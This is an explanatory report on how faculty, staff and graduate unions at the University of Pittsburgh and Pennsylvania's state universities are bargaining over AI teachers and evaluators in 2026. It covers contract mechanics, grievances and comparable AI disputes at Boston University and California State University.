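# Faculty Unions at Pitt and Pennsylvania's State Universities Bargain over AI in Teaching and Evaluation

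## Who is bargaining, and what does a union contract do?

In the fall of 2026, unions at the University of Pittsburgh and at Pennsylvania's state-owned universities were negotiating new contracts and wanted them to include protections against artificial intelligence (AI). *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026), an article for the nonprofit newsroom Pittsburgh's Public Source, described the aim as protection against "AI teachers and evaluators". The title refers to Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic.

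The technology at issue is mostly generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images or other material and produces new material of the same kind on request. A generative AI chatbot can draft a lecture, answer a student's question or write comments on an essay.

The employers are the University of Pittsburgh (Pitt) and Pennsylvania's State System of Higher Education (the State System). Pitt is a state-related university, meaning it receives state money but the state does not own it. The State System runs ten state-owned universities, including Indiana University of Pennsylvania, Slippery Rock and West Chester. The two employers bargain separately, and a clause that one accepts does not bind the other.

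### The unions

Pitt's faculty voted 1,511 to 612 in October 2021 to join the United Steelworkers (USW), Winter reported at the time in *University of Pittsburgh Faculty Unionize*. The USW is best known as a union of metal, mining and factory workers, but its membership in higher education is growing. Its faculty local includes full-time and part-time teachers, tenured or not, and librarians on all five Pitt campuses. It excludes the School of Medicine.

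Published counts of Pitt's unionized faculty range from "more than 3,000" to 3,500. The higher figure comes from the University of Pittsburgh's *Collective Bargaining Agreements* page and counts the bargaining unit, meaning all the employees covered by one union contract. Union membership is voluntary, and fewer people belong. Everyone in the unit gets the contract's pay and protections, but only those who sign a membership card and pay dues (1.5% of Pitt earnings, as of 2024) can vote on the contract. Press reports often call everyone in the unit a member.

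The Pitt faculty's first contract took more than two years to negotiate. Members ratified it in May 2024, and it ran through June 30, 2026, according to the United Steelworkers' *Pitt Faculty Ratify First Union Contract*. It set a minimum salary of $60,000 for most full-time faculty. It also gave faculty outside the tenure system a presumption of renewal after a short probationary period, with a narrow list of exceptions. The main exception is lack of work, which matters for AI because the presumption protects teachers only while there are courses for them to teach.

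Pitt's staff unionized next. On September 27, 2024, the Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board, the state agency that runs such elections, finished counting mail ballots that created two bargaining units, one for professional staff and one for nonprofessional staff. The USW represents both. The University of Pittsburgh's *Updates* (2026), a running log of the staff talks, begins with the first session on January 10, 2025, and the parties were still negotiating a first contract in late November 2026. Pitt's graduate student workers, also with the USW, are bargaining for a first contract too. The Pitt News, the student newspaper, reported that the staff and graduate unions each accepted an interim 2.5% raise in December 2025.

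The State System's faculty union is older than Pitt's, and its contract is more settled. The Association of Pennsylvania State College and University Faculties (APSCUF) represents about 5,000 faculty and coaches, by its own count in a December 1 bargaining update (APSCUF, 2026). The faculty side includes librarians, counselors and department chairs. Faculty and coaches have separate four-year contracts that both expire on June 30, 2027. Talks on the next contracts opened on August 7, 2026, for coaches and August 12 for faculty, the radio station WDAD reported in *Contract Talks Begin for Faculty at State System Schools* (2026).

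| Group | Employer | Union | Contract position in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Pitt | USW | First contract reached its end date June 30, 2026; bargaining a second |
| Staff (two units) | Pitt | USW | Bargaining a first contract since January 2025 |
| Graduate student workers | Pitt | USW | Bargaining a first contract |
| Faculty | State System | APSCUF | Contract in force to June 30, 2027; bargaining the next |
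| Coaches | State System | APSCUF | Separate contract, same end date; bargaining the next |

### How the parties make a contract

A collective bargaining agreement ("the contract") is a binding agreement between a union and an employer on pay and working conditions. The two sides write it one article at a time. One side proposes text on a single subject, the other responds with a counterproposal, and they exchange drafts until both accept the same text, which is called a tentative agreement.

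Bargaining can be slow. In the Pitt staff talks, an article on hours of work first came up on March 31, 2025, and the teams reached a tentative agreement on it nineteen months later, on October 30, 2026. They had settled other articles, such as the one on personnel files, within the first two sessions.

Negotiators usually discuss "non-economic" articles first, then those that involve money, such as salaries, benefits and leave, according to Bickford, a faculty union representative quoted by Wells in Pitt's faculty and staff newspaper, the University Times. Limits on AI could belong to either group. A rule about who may grade an exam requires no direct spending, but an employer that hopes to save on labor may see it as a cost.

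Late in the process, the parties also start to trade across subjects. On November 16, 2026, Pitt offered the staff union a package of six articles, including management rights, layoffs and bargaining unit work (the rules on who may do the unit's jobs), provided the union accepted all six. Eight days later, the union responded with its own package on much the same subjects and with the same condition. When articles are packaged this way, agreement on one can depend on a concession in another, so an outsider cannot easily tell from the list of open articles how close any of them is to being settled.

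A tentative agreement is not yet binding. Under standard language that Pitt attaches to its staff proposals, such as the University of Pittsburgh's *Seniority (Staff)* (2026), no tentative agreement becomes final until the parties agree on a full contract and the union's members ratify it. Until then, the bargaining teams can reopen settled text, as they did with the staff article on discipline and discharge. They tentatively agreed to that article in January 2025 and to a revised version in April 2026.

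Ratification is the members' vote on the whole agreement. In 2024, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on April 25, according to University Times' *Reaction to tentative union pact mostly positive, with questions*, and the union's bargaining committee and council of representatives recommended it. Under the rules in the Pitt Faculty Union's *We Have a Tentative Agreement!*, faculty had until May 1 to sign a membership card, electronic voting ran from May 3 to May 10, and a majority of valid ballots would decide the result. If the majority had voted no, the committee would have had to resume negotiations. A union organizer told the student newspaper The Pitt News that 88.4% of members voted and 98.3% of those voted yes (*Pitt Faculty Union votes to ratify first labor contract with University*).

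Members vote on the contract as a whole. They cannot approve the raises and send back a weak article on technology.

### What stays in force in the meantime

Bargaining often continues after the old contract expires, and in negotiations for a first contract there is no old contract. In the staff talks, Pitt says it is legally required to maintain the "static status quo," meaning that while the parties negotiate a first contract, the university may not unilaterally change anything the law requires it to bargain over.

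The rule delayed a raise for Pitt's staff but also shielded them from higher medical premiums. Pitt told staff that without an interim deal it would have had to freeze supplemental pay, including pay for staff who teach and raises on promotion, and the two sides signed a memorandum in January 2025 to continue those payments. The memorandum did not cover annual raises. In June 2025, Pitt offered a 2.5% raise together with the higher medical premiums that other employees were paying. The union refused the premiums, and the parties did not agree on the raise without them until December, when they backdated it to August 1. The rule could also delay a new use of AI, but only where Pennsylvania law requires the employer to bargain over that use.

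Pitt's faculty are in a different position because their contract's end date has passed. They were still bargaining eleven weeks after that date, on September 16, 2026, when the union rallied outside Posvar Hall before a session with the university. It is unclear whether the two sides signed an extension. If the status quo rule that Pitt applies to its staff also governs an expired contract, most of the 2024 terms would have continued without one. An extension would keep the whole contract in force, including articles that the rule might not cover.

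The State System's faculty have more time. APSCUF tells its members that the present contract "remains in effect while negotiations continue". The contract signed in April 2024, APSCUF and the Pennsylvania State System of Higher Education's *Agreement*, guarantees slightly less. It renews automatically each year after June 30, 2027, unless either side gives written notice that it wants to renegotiate. After such notice, that clause no longer guarantees renewal, and any protection after June 2027 would have to come from the law or a new agreement.

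### How a union enforces a clause

A promise in a union contract differs from one in a university policy mainly in how it is enforced. Under a contract, the union can file a grievance and, if management does not give way, take the dispute to an outside arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. The 2024 Pitt faculty contract provides for this process, called grievance arbitration. The union promoted it to members by arguing that the administration would no longer be the final judge of its own conduct.

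The State System's version shows the mechanics in detail. APSCUF and the Pennsylvania State System of Higher Education define a grievance as an allegation of a specific violation, misinterpretation or improper application of the contract, together with the remedy that the union or faculty member wants. A general complaint that a decision was unwise does not qualify. The grievance then climbs through four steps:

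1. The faculty member or the union raises it with the lowest-ranking manager who has authority to settle it.
2. If that fails, they put it in writing to the university president, normally within 40 days of the event or of learning about it. The president has 20 days to answer.
3. They can appeal to the chancellor of the State System, who has 30 days. Representatives of both sides also meet to go over the facts.
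4. APSCUF can take the case to binding arbitration. An individual professor cannot.

The union and management choose the arbitrator together, or the American Arbitration Association appoints one, and the two sides split the fee. If the union misses a deadline, management's last answer stands. The arbitrator may interpret the contract but may not add to, subtract from or modify it. This makes the exact wording worth bargaining over, especially because the contract also bars strikes and lockouts.

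Under Article 7 of APSCUF's existing contract, "no bargaining unit work may be assigned to another person" except as the article allows. If a dean gives a course worth three workload hours to an administrator outside the unit, no exception applies, and APSCUF wins a grievance, the university owes one twenty-fourth of a starting full professor's salary for each workload hour, or an eighth of that salary in total. The money goes to the affected department's professional development fund, and the teacher who lost the course has no individual claim to it under this article.

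If the dean gave the same course to a chatbot, the State System could argue that software is not "another person", so the article does not apply. APSCUF could point to the next sentence, which sets the payment for workload "assigned outside the bargaining unit" and does not mention a person. An arbitrator might accept either reading. The negotiators didn't need to settle the question when only another person could replace a professor. The uncertainty is a fair part of why a union would want the contract to mention AI explicitly.

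### Two kinds of evaluator

The word "evaluators" in Franklin's headline could refer to either of two jobs, and the difference between them matters a good deal in a contract.

AI grading is the use of AI to mark or comment on students' work. Grading is one of the duties of State System faculty under Article 4 of their contract, which lists "evaluating fairly and reporting promptly student achievement". A professor may use an AI grading tool or be displaced by it. AI performance evaluation is the use of AI to judge employees, in this case professors, for example when a university decides whether to renew, promote or discipline them.

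People currently evaluate professors. At the State System, a committee of at least three colleagues reviews student feedback, visits classes (at least twice a semester for faculty without tenure) and writes an evaluation. The department chair independently writes a second, and then the dean writes a third. None of them may judge teaching on a single piece of data. The committee and the dean may use other evidence if they disclose it and let the professor respond, which seems to allow evidence such as a software-generated score of recorded lectures. Pitt's 2024 faculty contract sharply limits the use of student surveys in judging teaching.

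A professor with 120 essays to mark may welcome an AI tool that drafts comments, and still reasonably object to a dean running their course materials through similar software before a tenure decision. A clause that simply banned "AI evaluation" might take away the professor's tool without clearly stopping the dean.

At the State System, the department chair and the members of the evaluation committee belong to the bargaining unit, and only the dean is management. If a university let software write the committee's report, it would be using AI both to judge one professor and to do the work of several others.

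## What protections did the unions seek, and where do the talks stand?

The unions wanted their next contracts to protect jobs that AI might take and to settle what part it may play in teaching, though they described these aims in broad terms. Franklin reported this on September 22, 2026, after talking to union leaders at Pitt and the state universities. She wrote that Pitt's faculty, graduate students and staff were seeking "security through contracts". Some unions also hoped to gain "clarity", because universities in the region were still working out AI's role on campus.

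Security and clarity are different requests. Security means a limit on the employer, such as a promise not to replace a teacher with software. Any definite rule would provide clarity, even one that let Pitt use AI graders whenever it liked.

Neither aim is contract language. It is unclear whether Pitt's faculty union, Pitt's graduate union or APSCUF has proposed a written AI clause to its employer, or how such a clause would define a teacher or an evaluator. It is also unclear how either administration has responded on AI. Both have taken positions on related subjects, such as control of academic affairs and budget limits, that give some idea of the resistance an AI clause might meet.

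The talks are at different stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | APSCUF and the State System open their faculty talks |
| September 16 | Pitt's faculty union rallies, then meets the university to bargain |
| September 22 | Franklin reports the unions' AI aims; Pitt and its staff union hold a session the same day |
| November 24 | Pitt and its staff union exchange proposals, with layoffs and pay still open |
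| December 1 | APSCUF and the State System discuss conduct, procedures and finances |
| December 9 | Next scheduled session for Pitt's staff |
| December 14 | Next scheduled session for the State System's faculty |

### Pitt's faculty

The September 16 rally is weak evidence of how much members care about AI in particular, because a rally before a bargaining session pressures the employer over the whole contract. It is unclear how far the faculty talks have moved since then.

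Pitt's faculty have used this tactic before. In December 2022, during the talks on their first contract, they planned a demonstration at the office of the provost, the university's chief academic officer. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Update April 13, 2024* (2024), a running log of those talks, the faculty believed the administration had not responded to some of their proposals. The administration said it needed more information before it could respond to some of them.

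At Pitt, an AI "evaluator" could mean one that grades students or one that reviews professors. Franklin paired AI evaluators with AI teachers, which suggests grading. But the evaluation of professors has been a contract subject at Pitt from the start. According to the same log, the two sides discussed performance evaluations in early 2023 and exchanged proposals on them on May 16 and again on June 22 of that year. A limit on AI in personnel reviews would therefore have an obvious place in the second contract.

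The University of Pittsburgh's *Management Rights* (2025), a September 25 proposal in talks with the staff union, would let the Board of Trustees keep "the entire management, control and conduct" of the university's academic, instructional, administrative and financial affairs. The proposal covers staff, not faculty, and Pitt has since made further proposals on the article. If the faculty contract contained the same language, the faculty union would want an explicit exception before relying on a promise about AI in the classroom.

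Pitt has also tied management rights to the question of who does the work. On May 21, 2026, it made the staff union an offer on bargaining unit work, on the condition that the union accept Pitt's earlier proposal on management rights, according to the university's log of the staff talks (University of Pittsburgh, 2026). A faculty clause against AI teachers would raise both issues. If Pitt bargains the same way with its faculty, their union may find it hard to negotiate over AI as a narrow question about technology.

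### Pitt's graduate student workers

If a university uses AI for grading, it could hire fewer of the graduate students who teach sections and mark assignments. Their interests can also differ from the faculty's, since a professor who wins the right to choose grading tools might choose software over a graduate assistant. A clause that protects only the instructor of record, the person formally responsible for a course and its grades, might not protect the assistant's work.

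The graduate workers voted overwhelmingly in November 2024 to join the USW, and bargaining began in February 2025. *Gagging Academia*, an article published later that year by Pittsburgh's Public Source, covers a dispute that could shape any AI clause they seek. The union wanted the contract to guarantee academic freedom, which broadly means being free to teach and do research according to one's own scholarly judgment. Wewer, the doctoral candidate who chaired the union's bargaining committee, said academic freedom had been one of the main topics from the start, along with health and safety.

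Pitt rejected the proposal twice. In July 2025 the union tried again under a new title, "Just Cause in the Exercise of Professional Judgment". The new version removed every mention of academic freedom and a point on "freedom in learning". Pitt rejected it the following month, according to the union's record of the talks. Pitt's spokesman, Jared Stonesifer, gave the reason to Pittsburgh's Public Source: "Graduate students are not faculty members and therefore academic freedom is not applicable." On October 9 graduate students read testimonies at a bargaining session about why the protection mattered to them.

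None of this was about AI. But if the graduate union now asked that teaching assistants be free to refuse AI grading tools as a matter of professional judgment, Pitt could repeat its 2025 answer that this kind of judgment belongs to the faculty. The union may have a better chance with a clause that bars the university from replacing graduate workers with software. Such a clause would not depend on academic freedom, so it could avoid that objection, though Pitt might still object on grounds of cost or management's authority.

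Pay has also caused conflict. In fall 2025, some members were frustrated with how slowly the university was bargaining, The Pitt News reported in *Graduate and staff unions denied livable wage raises amid University contract negotiations*. An interim raise followed in December, but not a full contract.

### The State System's faculty

APSCUF's talks have barely reached contract terms. The first faculty session, on August 12, covered the negotiation process, and the parties had not announced a date for the next one when WDAD reported on it four days later. On December 1, the teams were still discussing conduct and procedures.

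The State System also presented financial information at the December session, and by the union's account the presentation went badly. In a press release issued the same day, APSCUF's president, Kenneth M. Mash, said the union's team felt treated "like we did not know anything about higher education". He hoped it was "just a bump in the road" and that the chancellor and the State System did not think they could bully the union's members.

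The release does not mention AI, but this isn't evidence that APSCUF has dropped the subject, since the two sides were still agreeing on how to bargain. The December 1 session also gives no sign of how the State System would respond to an AI clause. Employers often present their finances to support a later position on pay, and the State System could use its presentation to support a position on labor-saving technology as well. It may argue that it can't afford to give up a possible saving, and APSCUF may reply that the saving would come from cutting its members' jobs.

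APSCUF can draw on advice from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a national union with which it is affiliated, when drafting a clause. In an AI toolkit dated May 29, 2026, AFT (2026) lists resources for unions that bargain over the technology. One is *AI Policy Is Labor Policy*, a guide by Troy A. Swanson of the Cook County College Teachers Union, an AFT local in Illinois. The guide raises concerns about staffing and job protection and also covers the opportunities that AI offers. APSCUF does not have to follow the toolkit.

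The State System's contracts with the faculty, coaches and nurses at its universities all expire on the same day. If it accepts an AI clause for one group, it can expect the others to ask for something similar, which may make it more cautious about agreeing to the first. The coaches' talks were due to resume on October 13.

### AI beside pay and job security

Pay and job security have dominated Pitt's recent bargaining. When faculty ratified their first contract in 2024, the United Steelworkers presented it as improving job security and raising wages. The two sides had also left those subjects until last.

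By March 29, 2024, Pitt and the faculty union had reached 24 tentative agreements, and Pitt's package that day covered most of the remaining issues, including pay, benefits, leave, management rights, layoffs and shared governance. On April 11, Pitt offered full-time faculty a $3,900 raise backdated to July 2023, another $3,140 from July 2024 and at least 2.5% from July 2025, on the condition that it could delay or cancel the annual raises if revenue or enrollment fell significantly, "in lieu of more severe measures" such as layoffs or program closures. The union accepted the raises but rejected that condition.

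Pitt said that condition would protect jobs because it could cut spending on raises before laying people off. For the union, it meant members might not get raises they had just bargained for. An AI clause could lead to a similar exchange, since Pitt can ask for flexibility on raises if the union asks it to give up a way of saving on labor. Members would then have to decide how much current pay they would trade for protection against a future risk.

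The staff talks suggest that wording on technology can be easier to settle than money. Pitt and the staff union tentatively agreed on an article called "Impact of Technology" on October 15, 2025. More than thirteen months later, they still had not agreed on layoffs, bargaining unit work or management rights, even though the union had offered four packages covering all three since August 2026.

The two sides were also far apart on pay. In November 2025, Pitt said the staff union had asked for a much larger wage increase than any other employee group received, at a time of "headwinds on higher education". On September 1, 2026, the union rejected a separate pay offer for the 2027 fiscal year and said it would deal with pay as part of its overall economic package. It presented a new compensation proposal on October 30.

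The parties may have settled the technology article first because it cost Pitt little, leaving the more expensive questions to the articles on layoffs and bargaining unit work. The early agreement therefore does not prove that staff care little about AI. The remaining articles could matter more to someone whose job AI can do. A strong layoff clause protects an employee whether the cause of the layoff is software, falling enrollment or a budget cut, and the union does not have to prove which.

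At the State System, the union's public campaign features job loss more prominently than AI. APSCUF's website menu links to a toolkit, an FAQ and a page for students on retrenchment, the State System's term for laying off faculty, but has no entry for AI. The menu is a rough measure of priorities, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Members were worried about layoffs before APSCUF had to bargain over chatbots, and the union can present AI as another possible cause.

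Pittsburgh unions can still bargain over AI as a separate subject. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI guardrails in a new contract that fall, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

### A strike vote over pay at the community college

The Community College of Allegheny County (CCAC), also in the Pittsburgh area, had the sharpest faculty dispute of the season, mainly over pay. Its faculty belong to AFT Local 2067, and their contract expired on August 31, 2026. On September 18 members voted to hold a strike authorization vote, WPXI's *CCAC faculty rally at North Side campus amid contract negotiations* (2026) reported, and 96% then voted to authorize a strike. Goldstein's *CCAC faculty authorize strike after offer of pay raises with 'strings attached'* (2026) dates the second vote to September. Authorization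 allows but does not require union leaders to call a strike, and in October the union's president, Stephen Bannister, would not say whether they would.

The faculty's rally on September 26, the day the college celebrated its 60th anniversary, was their first since the union formed in the 1970s, according to *CCAC faculty weigh walkout amid push for wage hike* (Franklin, 2026). They also picketed on October 13. By late October, the talks had lasted seven months.

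The union's pay figures help explain the anger. It calculated that CCAC's minimum starting salary was $46,781, about 14% below the $54,533 average for the state's community colleges. Westmoreland County Community College started its faculty at $60,000 for the same load of five three-credit courses a semester. Bannister said CCAC had offered higher pay in this round, but with "strings attached" that he declined to specify. The college told Goldstein that it wanted fair compensation for faculty and a contract that also gave fair value to students and taxpayers.

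Goldstein's account of the dispute does not mention AI. The comparison with Pitt is imperfect, because most of Pitt's full-time faculty already have a $60,000 minimum salary from their first contract and may have more room to bargain over other things. Even so, low pay and overwork led CCAC's faculty to authorize a strike, and it would be harder to build the same support around AI unless members saw it as an immediate threat to their income. APSCUF could not call a strike now in any case, because its current contract bars strikes.

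The CCAC dispute also suggests that an employer could agree to a study or committee on AI and then not act on the findings, unless the contract states what it must do with them. Faculty there only narrowly approved their previous contract, and one of its main attractions was a promise that an outside consultant would compare CCAC's wages with those of other community colleges. Bannister said the "goal and intent" was to adjust pay in the contract's third year according to the results. He said the study found wages well below those elsewhere, but the adjustment "did not happen".

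## How do universities use AI in teaching, grading and personnel decisions?

At Pitt and the State System, AI is so far mostly an optional tool for teachers and students. There are no known reports of a Pennsylvania public university replacing an instructor with AI. A case could have gone unreported, because a university that let a chatbot take over the work of one part-time teacher would have little reason to announce it.

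The threat AI poses to someone's job depends largely on who chose it and how much of the work it takes over. The table sorts the known uses by degree and includes two universities with AI disputes that unions cite as warnings.

| Degree of use | Pitt and the State System | Boston University and California State University |
|---|---|---|
| A tool the teacher chooses | Claude and other chatbots at Pitt; free Google AI training at the State System | ChatGPT accounts for everyone at California State |
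| A tool the university requires | No known case | No known case |
| AI doing part of a job | Chatbots that answer human resources and payroll questions at Pitt | A Boston dean's suggestion that ChatGPT give feedback during a strike; tutoring bots that a California State administrator offered to build |
| AI in place of a person | No known case | No known case, though unions feared it at both |

### The tools Pitt provides

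Pitt supplies Claude to its own students and employees, which gives the headline of Franklin's article a local basis. In October 2025 the university announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Pitt's provost, McCarthy, and its chief information officer, Henderson, wrote in *Update on Claude for Education Rollout* (2025) that faculty and staff would get Claude for Education, a version of the chatbot for universities, in the first week of December and that students would get it over winter break.

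The agreement was for one year. Henderson told Jones and Wells of the University Times that Pitt was "not locked in" and would assess the company at the end. Claude was still in service on August 13, 2026, when Pitt Digital, the university's technology department, posted the notice *Vendor Issue Affecting Claude for Education Access for New Users* (2026). It is unclear whether Pitt has since renewed the agreement or what it pays.

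*Using AI at Pitt?* (2026), an article from the university's news service, Pittwire, lists five generative AI tools. Students and employees can use Claude, Google Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and Google NotebookLM, which analyzes documents the user supplies. PittGPT, which Pitt designed for sensitive data, is only for faculty and staff. A version of Copilot that works inside Word, Excel and Outlook is available through Pitt and costs an extra $30 per user per month.

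Claude and Gemini both have a mode that responds to students with guiding questions instead of answers. This is the closest that Pitt's licensed software comes to teaching. A student who uses it for a problem set might skip a teaching assistant's office hours, but Pitt has not assigned the software any teaching duty.

Pitt's arrangement with Amazon also lets the university build its own applications on Claude for teaching, research and operations. Future uses may therefore be part of a course website or office system, where AI is harder for an individual employee to avoid than a chatbot they choose to open.

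Stonesifer, the university's spokesman, told the student newspaper that Pitt was offering the tools because some faculty would find uses that "complement their expertise, judgment and creativity". In The Pitt News' *AI platform Claude for Education launches for Pitt community members*, Annette Vee, an associate professor of English, supported the partnership for different reasons. She said many students already used AI products that trained on whatever they typed, while Pitt's agreement protects their data and gives all of them the same quality of tool. Angus Nicholson, a senior in mechanical engineering, was less convinced and asked at what point AI "replace[s] the need for professors".

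### AI in Pitt's courses and grading

Pitt lets instructors decide how AI is used in their courses. In their December 2025 announcement, McCarthy and Henderson told faculty that they "retain full authority" over AI in their courses and that using Claude was voluntary. Henderson told a faculty senate committee the same week that the university was not "foisting" Claude on anyone. It is unclear whether a graduate assistant has the same freedom when the supervising professor has already picked a tool.

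The University of Pittsburgh Teaching Center's *Teaching with Generative AI* offers sample syllabus language for three levels of student use: no AI, some AI with the teacher's permission, and broader use as long as students cite it. The center suggests that teachers use AI to write rubrics, quiz questions and lesson plans, answer basic student emails, and build a bank of comments for feedback on assignments, and it tells them to check and revise the results.

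Teachers who use a comment bank still do most of the grading, since they read each essay and decide which comment fits. The center advises teachers to get a student's consent before giving the essay itself to a chatbot. GAINS's *Resource Center*, an AI site for Pitt's arts and sciences faculty and graduate students, lists automated grading among the functions of AI teaching tools. Neither page shows how many people at Pitt, if any, grade this way.

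Pitt Digital's university-wide standard, *Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, is mostly about data. Employees may put private or restricted university data only into tools that Pitt has approved for such data. They must verify whatever the software produces, and they are accountable for how they use it. The standard has no specific rule on grading, hiring or evaluating employees, so a professor who let Claude suggest grades and then checked them would apparently comply, provided they handled student data properly.

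Employees who breach the standard can also be disciplined under the relevant union contract, and failing to verify AI output could count as a breach. Faculty therefore have a reason to want clear rules even if they like the tools.

The University of Pittsburgh School of Nursing's *Guidelines for Integrating Generative AI* warn faculty not to rely solely on AI detectors, which try to identify machine-written text, when disciplining a student. The guidelines cite the risk of false positives, particularly for non-native English speakers. They also suggest that faculty consider grading drafts, revision memos and brief oral defenses instead of only the final paper. These are sensible ways to see a student's own reasoning, but they take longer to grade, so AI can add to a teacher's workload as well as reduce it.

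### Office work and decisions about employees

The clearest example of AI doing part of a job at Pitt is in its offices. By January 2026, the university had public chatbots answering questions about human resources and payroll and was running four other pilots, according to *Overview of AI Tools/Capabilities*, a presentation by Pitt's technology department (McGaughey and Helfrich, 2026). The purpose was to answer users "without the need for a phone call or submitting a ticket", which staff would otherwise handle. It is unclear whether any staff job has changed as a result.

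Henderson also told Jones and Wells about a colleague who had automated parts of her job and could now do "three or four times more" of what she had been asked to do. He presented this as relief for someone who might otherwise feel overwhelmed. The staff union could reasonably worry that a manager would respond to the same gain by leaving the next vacancy unfilled.

It is unclear whether Pitt or the State System uses AI to advise students, screen job applicants or evaluate employees. The human resources chatbot answers questions, and there is no sign that it ranks or evaluates anyone. AI could still affect personnel decisions indirectly, through the records it creates. For example, Pitt has approved AI notetakers in Teams and Zoom, and an AI summary of a meeting about a professor's performance could end up in that professor's file.

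Conversations with chatbots are another kind of record. Administrators see only anonymized, aggregate statistics, according to Pitt Digital's *Generative AI @ Pitt*. The University of Pittsburgh's *Getting Started with Anthropic Claude for Education* states that administrators will not access conversations unless users share them. The December 2025 announcement, however, allowed access to conversations and uploaded files "in rare circumstances", where university policy and the law permit. Professors who use Claude to draft feedback or get advice about a difficult class might want to know whether a performance review could be one of those circumstances.

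### Training at the State System

The State System's main AI program is training offered through a partnership with Google, which began in 2023 and expanded in September 2025. Government Technology's *Penn. Universities Join Google AI for Education Accelerator* describes the training as free for students, faculty and staff. Five State System universities, including PennWest and Indiana University of Pennsylvania, are taking part in the self-paced online courses, and Millersville has joined too. It is unclear whether the State System also licenses a chatbot for all ten universities, as Pitt does for its campuses.

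System leaders have justified the program mainly by pointing to what students will need at work. Chancellor Fiorentino (2025) argued in *AI is not a fad* that "we are at risk of underestimating AI's impact" and that universities have a duty to prepare students for it. Diana Rogers-Adkinson, the chief academic officer, told the Central Penn Business Journal that college teaches students the critical thinking they need to apply AI with judgment.

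Neither official proposed using AI to teach with fewer people. But APSCUF could still point to the stated mission of the State System (PASSHE), which is to provide high-quality education "at the lowest possible cost to students" (PASSHE, 2025). A system with that mission will presumably consider any technology that could lower the cost of teaching.

Individual universities also have their own rules. PennWest University's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use* (2024) sets out which uses of AI are appropriate in students' academic work. Its stated purpose does not cover professors' use of AI in grading or deans' use of it in evaluations.

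### Boston University's advice during a strike

Unions' best-known example of a manager suggesting AI for strikers' work comes from Boston University. When graduate workers there went on strike in spring 2024, Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, emailed faculty suggestions for keeping classes on track. They included combining discussion sections, setting alternative assignments and using ChatGPT to "give feedback or facilitate 'discussion' on readings or assignments", according to *US Unions Take on Artificial Intelligence*, Press's article in the magazine Jacobin.

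The graduate workers' union, Local 509 of the Service Employees International Union, objected to any suggestion that AI could begin to replace their work. The university replied that neither it nor Sclaroff believed AI could replace graduate teaching assistants, and called the claim that they planned to replace them "patently false". It is unclear whether any professor took up the idea.

Both sides had a point. The dean offered professors an option for a temporary problem and did not announce a plan to cut jobs. But the feedback and discussions were the strikers' work, so a professor who took the option would have been using software in place of a teaching assistant. A strike puts pressure on a university by stopping work, and strikers have less leverage if software can do that work even passably for a few weeks. Pitt's graduate workers, who still have no first contract, could face the same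 problem if they strike.

### California State University's AI program

In February 2025, the California State University system (Cal State) announced a partnership with technology companies and California's governor to make AI tools, including ChatGPT, available on all 23 of its campuses. California State University (2025) described the goal as an "AI-powered higher education system". According to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), the first contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cost about $17 million for 18 months, and Cal State awarded it without competitive bids.

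Cal State renewed its OpenAI contract in May 2026 for three years at $13 million a year. By then, about 47% of students and staff had activated their accounts, according to *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026). With more than 530,000 people eligible, that is about $24 a year per eligible person, or roughly $52 per activated account if that share stays the same.

California State University says that access to AI and training in it are essential to preparing students, faculty and staff for the future. Some professors agree. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State argued that without the OpenAI contract, some students would have to rely on the limited free version of ChatGPT, which has weaker data protection. Others told EdSource that a general-purpose chatbot is badly suited to a university and that the system could not afford it (*California State University renews controversial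 system-wide contract with OpenAI*, EdSource report in Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

San Francisco State professors Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney give the critics' fullest account in *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). They write that almost none of the system's 27,000 faculty knew of the program before the chancellor announced it by email. They add that their campus proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors while Cal State was paying for ChatGPT.

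The layoffs are evidence that AI spending competes with salaries, but not that ChatGPT was going to teach those professors' courses. Canceling the $13 million contract would not have closed the budget gap, since that amount is about 9% of the $144 million in cuts the system faced when it renewed.

Alexander Sidorkin, then chief AI officer at Sacramento State, a Cal State campus, invited professors to send in their course materials and receive a custom AI tutoring bot. About 18 did so on the first day, he told the news organization CalMatters, whose report Piedmont Exedra published as *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*. Campus leaders then told him to retract the offer.

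In 2025 the California Faculty Association, the faculty union, complained to the state labor board about the tutoring bots. It also alleged that Sidorkin had created a mental health chatbot for times when no counselor was available. Cal State denied using any bots as counselors, and Sidorkin said he had only recommended ChatGPT as better than nothing. He thought the complaint made the union look like Luddites, because dozens of Sacramento State professors had built chatbots for their own courses.

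Sidorkin's comparison is fair for the software, but it also matters who controls it. A professor who builds a tutoring bot can correct it or switch it off. If a campus office runs the bot, the university could keep using it after the professor leaves. In a March 2026 settlement, Sacramento State agreed to meet with the union before introducing autonomous bots whose main purpose is to do union members' work or evaluate faculty, and the union withdrew the complaint.

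The union had filed a separate charge over the system-wide program, arguing that it could affect workloads and lead to job losses. Cal State refused to negotiate over the program. The labor board issued a complaint against the university in January 2026, which sent the case toward a hearing but did not decide it.

Even in California, CalMatters found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty labor with AI. Patrick Oberle, a geography professor and union member at Sacramento State, said a campus could do so gradually by encouraging professors to shift grading to AI, putting more students in each class and then hiring fewer people as others retire. He said this had not happened in any formal way. At Pitt, the faculty contract's presumption of renewal would not require the university to replace professors who retire.

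## How well does AI teach, grade and judge teachers?

The gradual replacement that Oberle described would be easier to defend if the software did the work as well as the people it displaced. AI can tutor well in short, structured sessions. Results over a whole course conflict. One large trial found higher exam scores and another found lower grades, and students in both still had an instructor. When software grades students or judges professors, it can look accurate on average while getting many individuals wrong.

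### Two tutoring trials from 2023

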